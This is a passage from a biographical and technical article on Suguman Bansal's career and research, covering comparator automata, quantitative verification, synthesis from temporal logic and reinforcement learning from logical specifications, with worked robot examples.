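# Suguman Bansal: career and research in formal methods and reinforcement learning

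## Career, honors and the basic ideas of her field

Suguman Bansal is a computer scientist and an assistant professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology in Atlanta. She works on formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses logic to specify exactly what a system must do, and then to check whether a system meets that specification or to build one that does. Her doctoral research dealt mainly with comparing the costs of system behaviors and with generating programs from logical formulas. Since 2020 she has also applied formal methods to reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns to act by trying actions and observing the results. On her homepage, she lists "Trustworthy AI" as the long-term goal.

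### Education and posts

Bansal studied mathematics and computer science at the Chennai Mathematical Institute in India from 2011 to 2014, earning an honors bachelor's degree. In August 2014 she moved to Rice University in Houston, where she earned a master's degree in 2016. Her adviser there was Swarat Chaudhuri, now a professor at UT Austin, whose research spans formal methods and AI. Her master's thesis, *Algorithmic Analysis of Regular Repeated Games*, was about games that the same players play round after round.

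She stayed at Rice for her doctorate, from September 2016 to June 2020, under Moshe Vardi. Vardi, a Distinguished Service Professor there, helped found the approach to verification that turns logical formulas into automata. In her dissertation, *Automata-Based Quantitative Verification* (2020), Bansal developed comparator automata, which read two sequences of numbers together and determine which has the larger total value.

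Bansal spent two summers of her doctorate, in 2017 and 2018, as an intern at Nokia Bell Labs in Murray Hill, New Jersey. Kedar Namjoshi mentored her both times, with Michael Emmi as a second mentor in 2017. In her dissertation's acknowledgements, she credits Chaudhuri with the advice to take the first offer and describes the daily brainstorming with Namjoshi as "tiring yet immensely fulfilling". In the spring of 2018, she spent three months at the Simons Institute in Berkeley during its program on real-time decision making.

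Rajeev Alur, a professor of computer and information science at the University of Pennsylvania, served on Bansal's thesis committee with Vardi and two other Rice professors, and signed her dissertation in May 2020. He was then her postdoctoral mentor at Penn from July 2020 to August 2022. Alur co-invented timed automata, which add clocks to ordinary automata.

She has been at Georgia Tech since January 2023 and was briefly visiting faculty at the National University of Singapore in 2023 and Nanyang Technological University in 2025. Georgia Tech lists her research areas as formal methods, artificial intelligence and programming languages. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) still listed Georgia Tech as her affiliation in October 2026.

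### Honors and grants

Bansal won her first research prize during her master's studies, a gold medal in the Association for Computing Machinery's 2016 Student Research Competition at POPL, a leading conference on programming languages. MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science named her a Rising Star in 2018 and 2021, as part of a program for young researchers who plan academic careers. According to her profiles there, in 2018 she was a doctoral candidate applying quantitative verification to decisions in systems with several agents, and by 2021 her interests had moved to "Assured Autonomy", the design of interactive systems with a high degree of assurance that they are safe and do their job.

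A 2020 Computing Innovation Fellowship from the Computing Research Association and the US National Science Foundation funded Bansal's postdoctoral years. Her CV lists the grant as $240,910, with Alur as principal investigator.

In 2023 she, Yong Li, Lucas Martinelli Tabajara, Vardi and Andrew Wells won the best paper award at ATVA, a conference on automated verification, for a paper on how to verify the strategies that synthesis tools produce. Li's theoretical computer science group at the University of Liverpool reported the award (TCS@Liverpool, *Atva Best Paper*, 2023). In the same year Lisa, a synthesis tool she helped to write, came third in one track of SYNTCOMP, the annual competition for such tools.

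Bansal has been a featured speaker on reinforcement learning from logical specifications at three conferences. She gave a keynote at the Static Analysis Symposium (SAS) in December 2022. In December 2024 she spoke at FSTTCS, an Indian conference on theoretical computer science. Her CV calls that talk a keynote in some places and an invited talk in another. In May 2025 she gave an invited tutorial at ETAPS, a group of European software conferences. The CV also lists a 2026 article on the same subject in *Communications of the ACM* among her honors.

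Bansal has received one Amazon Research Award, though her own pages date it to 2024 in one place and 2025 in another. Amazon lists her among 75 recipients in the fall 2024 cycle, for a project called "Certified Inductive Generalization in Reinforcement Learning". Bansal reports in *awards and honors* that the award brought $40,000 in cash and $20,000 in credits for Amazon's cloud services. Another grant, of about $12,000, supported a collaboration with S. Akshay of IIT Bombay during 2024.

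### Teaching, students and service

At Georgia Tech, Bansal teaches an undergraduate course on automata and complexity and graduate courses on logic in computer science and formal methods in reinforcement learning. Her homepage lists the logic course again for fall 2026. In the student evaluations included in her CV, her ratings as a lecturer range from 4.62 to 5 out of 5.

As of March 2026, she advised one doctoral student, Vignesh Subramanian, and five master's students, one of them jointly with Akshay in Bombay. Her CV then listed a paper with the master's student Amogh Palasamudram as under submission. It has since appeared as *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. Lu-Chin Chang, who began a master's project in January 2026, had a paper with Bansal by October. Two former students,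 Ramneet Singh and Yash Kankariya, also published conference papers with her on work they did before or during their master's and undergraduate degrees.

Most of her professional service is reviewing. She has sat on program committees for the main conferences in verification (CAV, TACAS), programming languages (POPL) and machine learning (NeurIPS, ICML), and on National Science Foundation panels in 2023 and 2024. She co-chaired a 2023 symposium on temporal logics for finite sequences and ran Georgia Tech's seminar on programming languages and software engineering in spring 2026.

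### Specifications, verification and synthesis

Suppose a robot has to drive across a warehouse to the loading dock while always avoiding the shelves. If the floor is divided into cells and the robot moves one cell at a time, a drive is a sequence of cells, or a *run*. A *specification* states precisely which runs are acceptable. Palasamudram and colleagues define it as a set of desirable runs. The robot's job is a reach-avoid task, in which it must reach a goal while staying inside a safe region. Subramanian's 2026 dissertation plan, *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*, treats such tasks as pieces that can be assembled into longer ones.

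In her dissertation, Bansal names *verification* as one of two cornerstones of formal methods. Verification means checking whether a given system satisfies a given property. For example, an engineer who has already written the robot's steering program may want to prove that every run it can produce is acceptable. If S is the set of runs the program can produce and P is the set the specification allows, the engineer must show that S is contained in P. A single run in S but outside P disproves the claim and shows the engineer where to look for the error.

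*Synthesis* starts with the property alone and is the problem of deciding whether any system satisfies it. In practice the engineer wants the system too, so a synthesis tool takes the specification and a description of the warehouse and constructs the steering program. The robot does not control everything on the floor; workers, for example, push carts into its way. Researchers therefore treat synthesis as a game between the system and its environment, in which a correct program is a strategy that wins whatever the environment does. For some warehouses no such strategy exists, and proving this is also a valid answer to the synthesis problem.

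### The task as a formula and as an automaton

Computers need the specification in a formal language. The most common choice in Bansal's field is *linear temporal logic* (LTL), a logic for statements about sequences of events. Its operator F means "eventually", G means "always", and the sign ¬ means "not". The robot's task becomes:

F dock ∧ G ¬shelf

The first half is true of a run if the robot stands at the dock at some step. The second half is true if at no step does it hit a shelf, and the sign ∧ ("and") requires both. A third operator, U for "until", gives a slightly different task:

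¬shelf U dock

This requires the robot to avoid shelves until it reaches the dock, but requires nothing afterwards. A robot that delivers its load and then backs into a shelf satisfies the second formula but violates the first. The English instruction could easily mean either, and much of the practical value of a formal specification is that the writer has to choose. Drives that end can be specified in LTLf, a version of the logic for finite sequences, in which "always" means "at every step up to the last".

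An *automaton* is an abstract machine that reads a sequence step by step and accepts or rejects it. For F dock ∧ G ¬shelf on finite drives, three states are enough: *driving*, *arrived* and *crashed*. The automaton starts in *driving* and stays there while the robot crosses empty floor. Reaching the dock moves it to *arrived*. Hitting a shelf moves it from either of these states to *crashed*, where it stays. It accepts the drive if it ends in *arrived*. To verify the steering program, a tool can run the program alongside the automaton and search their joint states for a drive that ends in *driving* or *crashed*.

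The properties described so far, such as whether the robot arrives, have yes-or-no answers. Bansal's dissertation contrasts them with *quantitative* properties, which attach a number to each run, such as the amount of battery the robot uses on the way.

### Uncertainty, policies and rewards

A robot's wheels can slip, so a command does not always move it to the intended cell. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) models this. It has a finite set of states (here the cells), a set of actions (the commands), an initial state, and, for every state and action, a fixed probability of landing in each possible next state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing the action in each situation. It may use the whole run so far or, if it is *memoryless*, only the current state. Because slipping can make even a good plan fail, the natural measure of a policy is the probability that it produces a run satisfying the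 specification. In reinforcement learning, the learner knows the states and actions but not the transition probabilities, and has to find a good policy by sampling moves, usually in a simulator.

Most reinforcement learning, though, starts from a *reward function* rather than a formula. The function gives numbers to states and actions, and the learner tries to maximize their total. The obvious translation of the robot's task is a reward of 1 for reaching the dock and 0 for everything else, with the drive ending at the dock or at the first collision. Standard algorithms usually maximize a *discounted sum*, in which rewards shrink by a fixed factor γ, between 0 and 1, with each step. As Palasamudram and colleagues point out, a run that first reaches the target at step k then earns γ to the power k instead of 1. Faster runs therefore score higher, although speed is not part of the specification.

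Suppose the robot can take two routes to the dock. A narrow aisle takes 5 steps, but on the last step the robot slips into a shelf with probability 0.1. A longer route takes 25 steps and is completely safe.

| What the robot maximizes | Narrow aisle | Long way round | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of satisfying the formula | 0.90 | 1.00 | Long way round |
| Discounted reward, γ = 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.07 | Narrow aisle |
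| Discounted reward, γ = 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.78 | Narrow aisle |
| Discounted reward, γ = 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.98 | Long way round |

Even with a discount factor of 0.99, the robot picks the route that crashes one time in ten. It switches to the other route when the factor reaches about 0.995. That threshold depends on the lengths of the routes and the chance of slipping, and the learner does not know the chance of slipping in advance.

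An engineer might instead penalize collisions, for example with a reward of −10. At γ = 0.9 the narrow aisle is then worth about −0.06, and the robot takes the long way round as it should. But if pallets block the long way, the same reward function makes the robot stay parked, because doing nothing earns 0. Under the formula, trying the aisle is better, because it succeeds with probability 0.9 and staying parked never succeeds. A warehouse manager could reasonably prefer that the robot stay parked. The formula treats a crash and a robot that never leaves its bay as equal failures, and anyone who thinks the crash is worse has to add that to the specification.

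## Rice University, 2014 to 2020: comparing quantities with automata and building programs from logic

For her doctorate at Rice, Bansal studied systems in which every run is assigned a number, such as the energy a motor uses, which makes it possible to rank failures or successes. She looked for ways to prove statements about those numbers. In the same years, she worked with colleagues at Rice and Nokia Bell Labs on synthesizing programs from purely logical formulas.

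### Two obstacles to reasoning about costs

The main verification problem in the thesis is *quantitative inclusion*. For example, an engineer may have models of an old motor and a new one. Both respond to the commands "on", "off" and "slow", and each transition is labeled with the energy it uses. The engineer wants to know whether the new motor uses no more energy than the old one on every sequence of commands. Bansal points out that ordinary verification is a special case. If a run has value 1 in a set that contains it and 0 in a set that does not, then a set of runs S is contained in a set P exactly when no run has a higher value in S than in P.

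How hard the problem is depends on how the engineer totals the energy. When Bansal began, the picture was this:

| Way of totaling | What it measures | Difficulty of quantitative inclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Limit superior | The largest number that keeps recurring | PSPACE-complete |
| Limit average | The long-run average per step | Undecidable |
| Discounted sum, integer factor | A total in which later numbers count for less | Somewhere between PSPACE and EXPTIME |
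| Discounted sum, other factors | The same | Unknown whether any algorithm exists |

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, and the PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in it. EXPTIME is the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can solve every case.

The algorithms, like the results, had little in common. To check whether any run's total exceeds a given threshold, researchers used linear programming for discounted sums, detected negative cycles for limit averages, and computed the heaviest cycles for the limit superior. Progress on one way of totaling therefore did little for the others, which Bansal calls a "lack of generalizability".

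She calls the other obstacle "separation-of-techniques". Most algorithms began with a structural step, which used automata or graphs, and then passed the result to a numerical method such as linear programming. The structural step could make the system exponentially larger before the numerical solver started. Size is a problem in planning too. If a robot shares an n × n grid with another moving robot, the game has on the order of n⁴ states, or 100 million for a 100 × 100 grid.

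### The comparator automaton

In *Comparator automata in quantitative verification* (2018), Bansal, Chaudhuri and Vardi proposed a remedy for both obstacles, the *comparator automaton*. Each comparator is defined for a way f of totaling a sequence, a relation such as ≤, and a bound μ on the size of the numbers. For ≤, it reads two infinite sequences A and B of whole numbers between −μ and μ, one pair at a time, and accepts them exactly when f(A) ≤ f(B). Bansal explains in *Automata-Based Quantitative Reasoning* that this replaces a numerical comparison with a question about whether an automaton accepts its input. The structural and numerical steps can then use the same tools. The method works when the comparator needs only finitely many states.

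Discounted sums show how an automaton with a few states can compare the totals of two infinite sequences. In the thesis, the discount factor is d = 1/γ, where γ is the factor from the robot example, so d is greater than 1. Suppose that d = 2 and every number in a sequence is 0 or 1. The total is then a₀ + a₁/2 + a₂/4 + ….

The automaton does not need to remember the sequences. It keeps only a gap g, which is A's lead over B in units of the current step. The gap starts at 0. When the automaton reads the next numbers a and b, it updates the gap:

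g becomes 2g + (a − b)

Each new number counts half as much as the one before it, so the old lead doubles when measured in the new units. From any point on, B can recover at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, by having a 1 wherever A has a 0. So once the gap exceeds 1, A has the larger total whatever follows, and B does once the gap falls below −1. The automaton therefore needs separate states only for gaps of −1, 0 and 1.

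| Current gap | a − b = −1 | a − b = 0 | a − b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | B is larger | B is larger | −1 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | A is larger | A is larger |

If A = 1, 0, 0, 0, … and B = 0, 1, 0, 0, …, the gap goes to 1, stays at 1, and then reaches 2, which shows after three steps that A is larger. The totals are 1 and 1/2. If B is 0, 1, 1, 1, … instead, the gap goes to 1 and stays there forever, which means a tie, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … also equals 1. Comparing the sequences digit by digit would wrongly rank A higher at the first step, for the same reason that 0.999… and 1 look different but are equal.

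### Why the discount factor has to be an integer

In general, later terms can offset a gap of at most μ/(d − 1). If d is an integer, the gap is an integer, so only finitely many values lie within that bound. Bansal shows that the number of states grows only in proportion to μ. For the relation ≤ alone, the automaton can be slightly smaller. In the example, a gap of −1 is enough to establish that A ≤ B, since A can catch up with B but not overtake it.

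With d = 1.5 and the same numbers 0 and 1, later numbers can offset a gap of up to 2. One possible series of gaps within this bound begins 1, 1.5, 1.25, 0.875, 1.3125, 0.96875. Each gap has one more binary digit after the point than the last, so no gap repeats, and an automaton that stored the gap would need infinitely many states.

Bansal proves that no finite comparator exists when the discount factor d is a fraction and not a whole number, even if the comparator avoids storing the gap. For factors above 2, she constructs a sequence whose comparison with a fixed value is still undecided after any finite number of steps. A finite automaton would have to be in the same state after two different beginnings of this sequence, and would then treat all their continuations alike. From this she derives a polynomial equation for d with integer coefficients and a leading coefficient of −1. A fraction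 p/q in lowest terms can solve such an equation only if q divides −1, which would make d an integer and contradict the assumption. For factors between 1 and 2, she relies on an earlier proof.

The restriction to integers rules out the values of d that reinforcement learning and planning normally use, which are just above 1. For example, γ = 0.99 corresponds to d ≈ 1.01. The smallest allowed value, d = 2, corresponds to γ = 0.5, which reduces a reward ten steps away to less than a thousandth of its value.

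### Comparing two systems

For the two motors, the comparator-based algorithm goes through the following steps:

1. It runs both models side by side on the same commands and feeds their two streams of energy figures to the comparator.
2. It keeps every run of the new motor for which the old motor has a run, on the same commands, that costs at least as much.
3. It checks whether this collection contains all the runs of the new motor. If a run is missing, its commands are a counterexample.

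The last step is ordinary containment between automata, which researchers had studied for decades. The same procedure works for every way of totaling that has a finite comparator, and quantitative inclusion is PSPACE-complete for all of them. For discounted sums with integer factors, this settled a question that had been open for 15 years. Input size in this result depends on the size of the numbers rather than how many digits they have, so a weight of 1,000 counts as 1,000 units of input. The method cannot handle limit averages because they have no finite comparator.

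For discount factors d between 1 and 2, Bansal and Vardi developed an approximate method. After each step they round the gap down to a multiple of (d − 1)ε, where ε is a chosen precision. This leaves finitely many gaps, and because discounting shrinks earlier rounding errors, the final total is too low by less than dε. Their algorithm combines this with a similar approximation from above. If neither gives a definite answer, it halves ε and tries again. A user who interrupts it still learns that the new system's total is at most dε higher than the old one's.

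If the new system costs more on some sequence, the algorithm will eventually detect this. Otherwise, it may run forever. Bansal developed the method for finite sequences, and as of 2020 nobody knew whether an algorithm that always stops was possible. The running time is also a problem, because it is exponential in a quantity that includes 1/(d − 1)², which is 9,801 when γ = 0.99.

### Testing automata against linear programming

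In *Automata vs linear-programming discounted-sum inclusion*, a 2018 CAV paper, Bansal, Chaudhuri and Vardi built and compared two tools for integer discount factors, since an algorithm in a better complexity class does not always give a faster program. DetLP follows the older approach of making the second automaton deterministic, so that each input leads to only one run, and then using linear programming. QuIP uses a comparator and passes the final containment check to RABIT, an existing solver.

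No standard set of test problems existed, so they generated automata at random. The first automaton in each pair had 10 states, and the size of the second increased in steps of 25, up to 1,500 states. The discount factor was 3. They ran each setting 50 times, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per run and 8 GB of memory per machine.

QuIP's median running time grew linearly with the size of the second automaton, while DetLP's grew quadratically, but DetLP consistently solved more of the problems. When QuIP failed, it was almost always because RABIT ran out of memory. DetLP's failures were also mostly due to running out of memory, either while making the automaton deterministic or while processing the result. Linear programming took a negligible share of DetLP's running time, so a faster numerical solver would hardly have helped.

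Worst-case theory had predicted the opposite ranking on speed. The PSPACE result relies on a containment algorithm that nobody uses in practice, and with a solver like RABIT, QuIP's worst case is worse than DetLP's. In the thesis, Bansal recommends trying QuIP first with a short time limit and turning to DetLP if it fails. However, random automata may not resemble real systems such as motors, so the growth rates are weak evidence about them.

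### Comparisons that end after finitely many steps

Bansal and Vardi removed QuIP's bottleneck in a 2019 CAV paper, *Safety and co-safety comparator automata for discounted-sum inclusion*. In the worked example, if A's total is larger than B's, the gap exceeds 1 after some finite number of steps, and nothing later can change the result. This makes "A ≤ B" a *safety* property, meaning that any violation shows up in finite time, and "A > B" a *co-safety* property, meaning that it can be confirmed in finite time whenever it holds. Bansal and Vardi proved that all discounted-sum comparisons are one of these two types, even with fractional factors, although only integer factors give finite automata.

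This matters for containment checks, which test whether one automaton accepts everything another does. A solver usually has to construct the complement of the first automaton, which accepts exactly what the first rejects. If the first is a general automaton on infinite sequences with n states, its complement can have about 2 to the power n log n states. For safety and co-safety automata, a simpler construction needs only about 2 to the power n. A program can also build this complement piece by piece and stop as soon as it finds a counterexample.

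They put this into a third tool, QuIPFly. In new tests on random automata, each automaton had up to 1,500 states and each run had a limit of 900 seconds. QuIPFly solved every problem in a fraction of that time. It was at least ten times faster than QuIP, which struggled to finish half of the problems with more than 1,000 states. On 50 problems with 75 states per automaton, it was 100 to 10,000 times faster than DetLP. QuIPFly was a prototype in Python, which is normally much slower than the C++ used for QuIP and DetLP, so the gain almost certainly came from the algorithm.

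### Good enough instead of optimal

Bansal then turned from verification to synthesis with costs. As in ordinary synthesis, the system plays a game against its environment. They move a token along the transitions of a graph, with the system trying to keep the discounted cost low and the environment trying to raise it. With Vardi and Krishnendu Chatterjee of the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, Bansal argued for replacing the usual search for the optimal cost with *satisficing*, which means finding a strategy that keeps the cost below a given threshold whatever the environment does. A robot, for example, has to finish its job before the battery runs out, but it rarely has to use the least possible charge. *On Satisficing in Quantitative Games* appeared at TACAS in 2021, though most of the work is already in the thesis.

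The standard way to find the optimum is *value iteration*, which computes the best achievable cost for games that last one move, then two, and so on. Each round adds the cost of a move to the discounted value of the state it leads to, and takes the minimum or maximum depending on whose turn it is. For a game with |V| states and |E| transitions and an integer discount factor, the three researchers proved that this can take on the order of |V|² rounds. They constructed a game with two loops, one of which is better when the game is short and the other only when it is long.

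| Method (integer discount factor) | Steps in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Value iteration, each arithmetic operation counted as one step | \|V\|² · \|E\| |
| Value iteration, operations on long numbers counted bit by bit | \|V\|⁴ · \|E\| |
| Satisficing with a comparator | \|V\| + \|E\| |

For a game with 1,000 states and 5,000 transitions, the first expression comes to 5 billion and the last to 6,000, before constant factors. The comparator method takes far fewer steps because it tracks the gap between the cost so far and the threshold. The player who wants a low cost only has to avoid states where exceeding the threshold is certain, or reach states where staying below it is certain. Algorithms for such games take linear time. The bound leaves out the size of the comparator, which grows with the largest weight.

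Satisficing also combines better with logical goals. Suppose a robot must eventually visit the dock, the visit costs 1, everything else is free, and d = 2. The robot can always halve the cost by waiting one more step, so no optimal strategy exists. But if the threshold is 0.1, any visit after four or more steps meets it, since 1/16 is less than 0.1. Because the threshold and the logical goal both become automata, they can be combined in a single game on a graph.

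The exact method again needs an integer discount factor. In *On Synthesis from Satisficing and Temporal Goals* (2022), Bansal, Lydia Kavraki, Vardi and Andrew Wells used approximation to extend it to fractional factors and tried it on robot planning problems.

### Programs that cannot see everything

Alongside the thesis, Bansal published two papers on synthesis with Namjoshi, her mentor at Bell Labs, and his colleague Yaniv Sa'ar. Both papers deal with programs that must act on incomplete information.

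Most synthesis methods assume that the program and its environment move in lockstep, so that the program sees every input. In an *asynchronous* system, a program reads its inputs at moments it does not control. The warehouse robot, for example, may check a sensor twice and miss a cart that passed in between. A correct program must satisfy its formula under every possible timing. Researchers already knew how to translate this problem into lockstep synthesis, but the translation was too complex for practical use. In *Synthesis of asynchronous reactive programs from temporal specifications* (2018), the three gave a simpler translation with an exponentially smaller automaton. For several useful classes of formulas, they could solve Boolean constraints instead of using automata.

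Their second paper, on the synthesis of *coordination programs*, appeared at POPL in 2020. The devices in a building or the robots in a team already have their own programs, and the task is to construct another program, the coordinator, that directs them so that the whole group satisfies an LTL formula. Some of the devices' actions are hidden from the coordinator, and a device may respond to the same instruction in different ways. The method handles both difficulties for any LTL formula, and a prototype produced compact coordinators for several examples. The problem is PSPACE-hard in the size of the group, so large groups are likely to remain difficult.

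### Lisa and the checking of synthesized strategies

Bansal also worked with Yong Li, Lucas Tabajara and Vardi on synthesis from LTLf, the logic for finite sequences. A tool for this task turns the formula into a deterministic automaton and then solves a game on it. The conversion is the bottleneck because, in the worst case, the size of the automaton is doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

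Earlier tools stored the automaton either explicitly or symbolically. An *explicit* representation lists every state, which lets the tool merge states that behave alike to get the smallest possible automaton, but this becomes slow when there are many states. A *symbolic* representation encodes the states as strings of bits and describes the transitions with Boolean formulas. It can be very compact, but without merging, the number of states may grow so much that being compact no longer helps.

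Lisa, which the four presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2020, uses both. It splits a formula at its "ands", builds a small explicit automaton for each part, and combines the smallest ones first, merging equivalent states after each step. When the automata become too large, it switches to the symbolic form. The warehouse formula F dock ∧ G ¬shelf shows why early merging helps. Each half needs an automaton with two states, and combining them gives four. In two of these, the robot has hit a shelf, and they differ only in whether it has reached the dock. Both can only lead to rejection, so merging them leaves the three states *driving*, *arrived* and *crashed*. The savings multiply in long formulas. The approach depends on formulas that split into many parts, as specifications made of separate requirements often do. Lisa took third place in a SYNTCOMP track in 2023.

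Synthesis tools can have bugs, so their users may want to verify the strategies they produce. Bansal, Li, Tabajara, Vardi and Wells studied this verification problem in *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces*, the paper that won the ATVA award in 2023. An LTLf strategy can be *terminating*, which means it ends the run itself and the finished run must satisfy the formula, or *non-terminating*, which means it continues forever and only some finite initial part of the run has to satisfy the formula.

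Terminating and non-terminating strategies are equally hard to synthesize, but the five researchers proved that non-terminating ones are much harder to verify. Checking a terminating strategy is PSPACE-complete. Checking a non-terminating one is complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory, because the checker has to rule out an infinite run on which the formula is never true. The researchers therefore recommend that LTLf tools produce terminating strategies.

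## University of Pennsylvania, 2020 to 2022: reinforcement learning from logical specifications

Bansal's work at Rice assumed that the engineer has a complete model of the system. At Penn, she turned to reinforcement learning, in which the learner has no such model. She worked mainly with Alur, Osbert Bastani and Kishor Jothimurugan. The four studied how far a logical formula can replace a reward function and developed algorithms that learn from formulas.

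### Separating the task from the guidance

In their 2025 tutorial *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues argue that whoever designs a reward function has to both state the task and choose numbers that lead the learner toward it, which is called *reward shaping*. For a robot that carries boxes, the engineer must decide when to give rewards, how to weigh collisions against deliveries, and how much intermediate feedback to provide. A bonus for moving closer to the dock may speed up learning, but it can also change which policy earns the most reward. With the formula F dock ∧ G ¬shelf, the engineer states only the task.

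An ordinary reward function depends only on the current state and action, so it cannot express some tasks. Suppose the robot has to visit a location and then come back. In the corridor along the way, the right direction depends on whether the robot has already reached the location, which the reward function cannot reflect. A logical formula can specify the two goals in order. Engineers can also solve the problem with rewards by adding an automaton that tracks the stage of the task, a combination known as a *reward machine*.

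*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) gives two further advantages of using a formula. An engineer can check a finished policy against it independently of the training. The learner also has the formula before it starts, whereas it finds rewards only by exploring, so an algorithm can use the formula's structure to plan. The four researchers' proposal for an AAAI tutorial presents the subject as part of building trustworthy AI by combining logical reasoning with machine learning. The 2026 article in *Communications of the ACM* is also a tutorial-style introduction to the theoretical limits and practical solutions.

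### Why discounted rewards cannot replace the formula

Translating the formula into rewards makes it possible to use the good algorithms that already exist for discounted rewards, but the warehouse example showed that a simple translation can fail. The 2025 tutorial has a cleaner example with four states: a start, a goal, a dead end and a waiting state. From the start, the robot can either gamble, which takes it to the goal or the dead end with equal probability, or go to the waiting state, from which it moves to the goal with probability ε at each step. It earns 1 for every step in the goal, and it never leaves the goal or the dead end.

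| | Gamble | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of reaching the goal | 0.5 | 1 |
| Expected discounted reward | γ / (2(1 − γ)) | εγ² / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γε)) |
| With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01 | 4.5 | 0.74 |

Waiting always succeeds, but it takes 100 steps on average when ε is 0.01, and by then discounting has removed most of the reward. The learner therefore prefers the policy that fails half the time. Waiting earns more only if γ is above 1/(1 + ε), which is about 0.9901 here and about 0.999 if ε is 0.001. Every discount factor below 1 is too low for some value of ε, which the learner does not know.

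Alur and colleagues proved that no reward function avoids this problem, even if the rewards may depend on the whole history of the run. Their proof starts by assuming the opposite, that some reward function always ranks the best policy first, whatever the transition probabilities. In an environment where the gamble always reaches the goal and the robot can never leave the waiting state, the rewards must then favor the gamble by some margin. Because of discounting, rewards after some step t are too small to cancel that margin.

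If the probabilities change slightly, the gamble can fail, though very rarely. The robot also eventually leaves the waiting state, but it is almost certainly still there at step t. The expected rewards barely change, so the gamble still has the higher one. But waiting now reaches the goal with certainty and the gamble does not, which contradicts the assumption.

This problem has partial solutions. Other researchers had found translations that work for all LTL formulas if the discount factor is high enough, but as in the four-state example, how high depends on the unknown probabilities. Another option is to maximize the long-run average reward per step. This works for reachability, because a robot that receives a reward of 1 on every step after arriving has an average of 1 however late it arrives. It can fail for recurring tasks such as "visit the checkpoint again and again, forever". A robot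 that visits once every million steps satisfies this formula, but its average reward is close to that of a robot that never visits. Alur and colleagues proved that no single reward machine that reads only the labels in the formula works for this task in every environment. They left open whether one tailored to the states of a particular environment could.

### Why no fixed number of samples is enough

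If translation fails, an algorithm might still learn from the formula directly. The standard test is whether it has a *PAC* ("probably approximately correct") *guarantee*, which means that, with high confidence, it will find a near-optimal policy after a number of samples known in advance. That number may depend on the size of the environment and the required accuracy, but not on the transition probabilities. Algorithms with this guarantee exist for discounted rewards but are impossible for specifications without a time limit, even when the task is just to reach a goal.

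The tutorial proves this with a three-state environment, which one can picture as a robot and two doors. The robot starts at door A, and its task is to get through either door. It can wait there or move to door B, from which it cannot return. One door never opens, and the other opens with a tiny probability x at each step.

| | Door A | Door B | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | Never opens | Opens with probability x | Move to B |
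| Environment 2 | Opens with probability x | Never opens | Stay at A |

The two environments are nearly identical, but the best policy for one never succeeds in the other. If x is one in a million and the algorithm stops after 1,000 samples, probably no door will have opened in either environment, so the algorithm will have no basis for choosing a policy. A compromise, such as waiting at A for a million steps before moving to B, doesn't solve the problem, because x could be one in a billion. Discounted rewards avoid this problem because a small change in the probabilities changes a policy's total reward only slightly.

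Alur and colleagues give the full proof for a safety task, in which the robot must never collide. The robot can stay in its parking bay or move to another. One bay is perfectly safe, but the other has a tiny chance of a collision at every step, so a collision there is certain in the long run. Again there are two environments, depending on which bay is safe, and no policy is near-optimal in both.

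Suppose an algorithm outputs a policy after each sample and, with probability at least 0.9, outputs at most N bad policies in total. The researchers consider the first 2N + 1 policies and make collisions rare enough that, with probability at least 0.9, none occurs in that time. Until a collision occurs, the algorithm receives the same observations in both environments. The probability that no collision occurs and most of these policies suit the first environment is therefore at least 0.8, and the same is true for the second environment. These two outcomes cannot happen in the same training run, because the two majorities would share at least one policy, and no policy suits both environments. Their probabilities therefore cannot add up to more than 1, which contradicts the total of at least 1.6.

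Cambridge Yang, Michael Littman and Michael Carbin reached a more general result at the same time in *Reinforcement Learning for General LTL Objectives Is Intractable* (2021). They showed that an LTL formula allows a PAC guarantee if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether a run satisfies the formula.

A deadline removes the obstacle because it makes very rare events unimportant. If the robot has only 1,000 steps and the door opens with a probability of one in a million per step, the best policy succeeds only about one time in a thousand, so choosing the wrong door barely lowers the chance of success. Real robots usually have deadlines, for example because their batteries run out.

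Extra knowledge about the environment also helps. If the engineer knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01, then a door that stays shut for 1,000 steps almost certainly never opens. Knowing which transitions are possible is also enough. Bansal later worked on guarantees based on the expected length of successful runs. In 2021, she and her colleagues did not know whether any algorithm could give a weaker, *asymptotic* guarantee for all of LTL, meaning that its policies become optimal in the limit, with no bound on how long that takes. They also noted that existing algorithms often worked well in practice, and suggested that realistic environments may have structure that the theory leaves out.

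### DIRL: one policy for each leg of the task

When a task has a deadline of H steps, its formula is easy to translate into rewards. The learner gets 1 at the end if the run satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. But it gets no useful feedback until it completes the whole task by luck. A long task may also offer a choice early on, and the option that is easier to learn can leave no way to finish the task. In *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (2021), Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues presented DIRL, an algorithm that avoids both problems by splitting the task into subtasks.

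The user writes the task in SPECTRL, a language that Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani had introduced in 2019. It has four constructions:

- *achieve b*: reach a state where b is true
- *φ ensuring b*: do φ while keeping b true throughout
- *φ₁; φ₂*: do φ₁, then φ₂
- *φ₁ or φ₂*: do either one

In the paper's main example, a robot starts in the bottom-left corner of a building with nine rooms. It must go to the top-left or the bottom-right room, then to the top-right room, and avoid an obstacle all the way:

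((achieve top-left or achieve bottom-right); achieve top-right) ensuring ¬obstacle

DIRL turns this into an *abstract graph*. The vertices are the start and the three target rooms, and each edge is a leg of the journey with its safety condition. Any path from the start to the last room satisfies the formula. DIRL builds the graph from the formula alone, so the graph includes an edge from the bottom-right room to the top-right one, although walls block that route. The robot has to learn from experience that the route is blocked.

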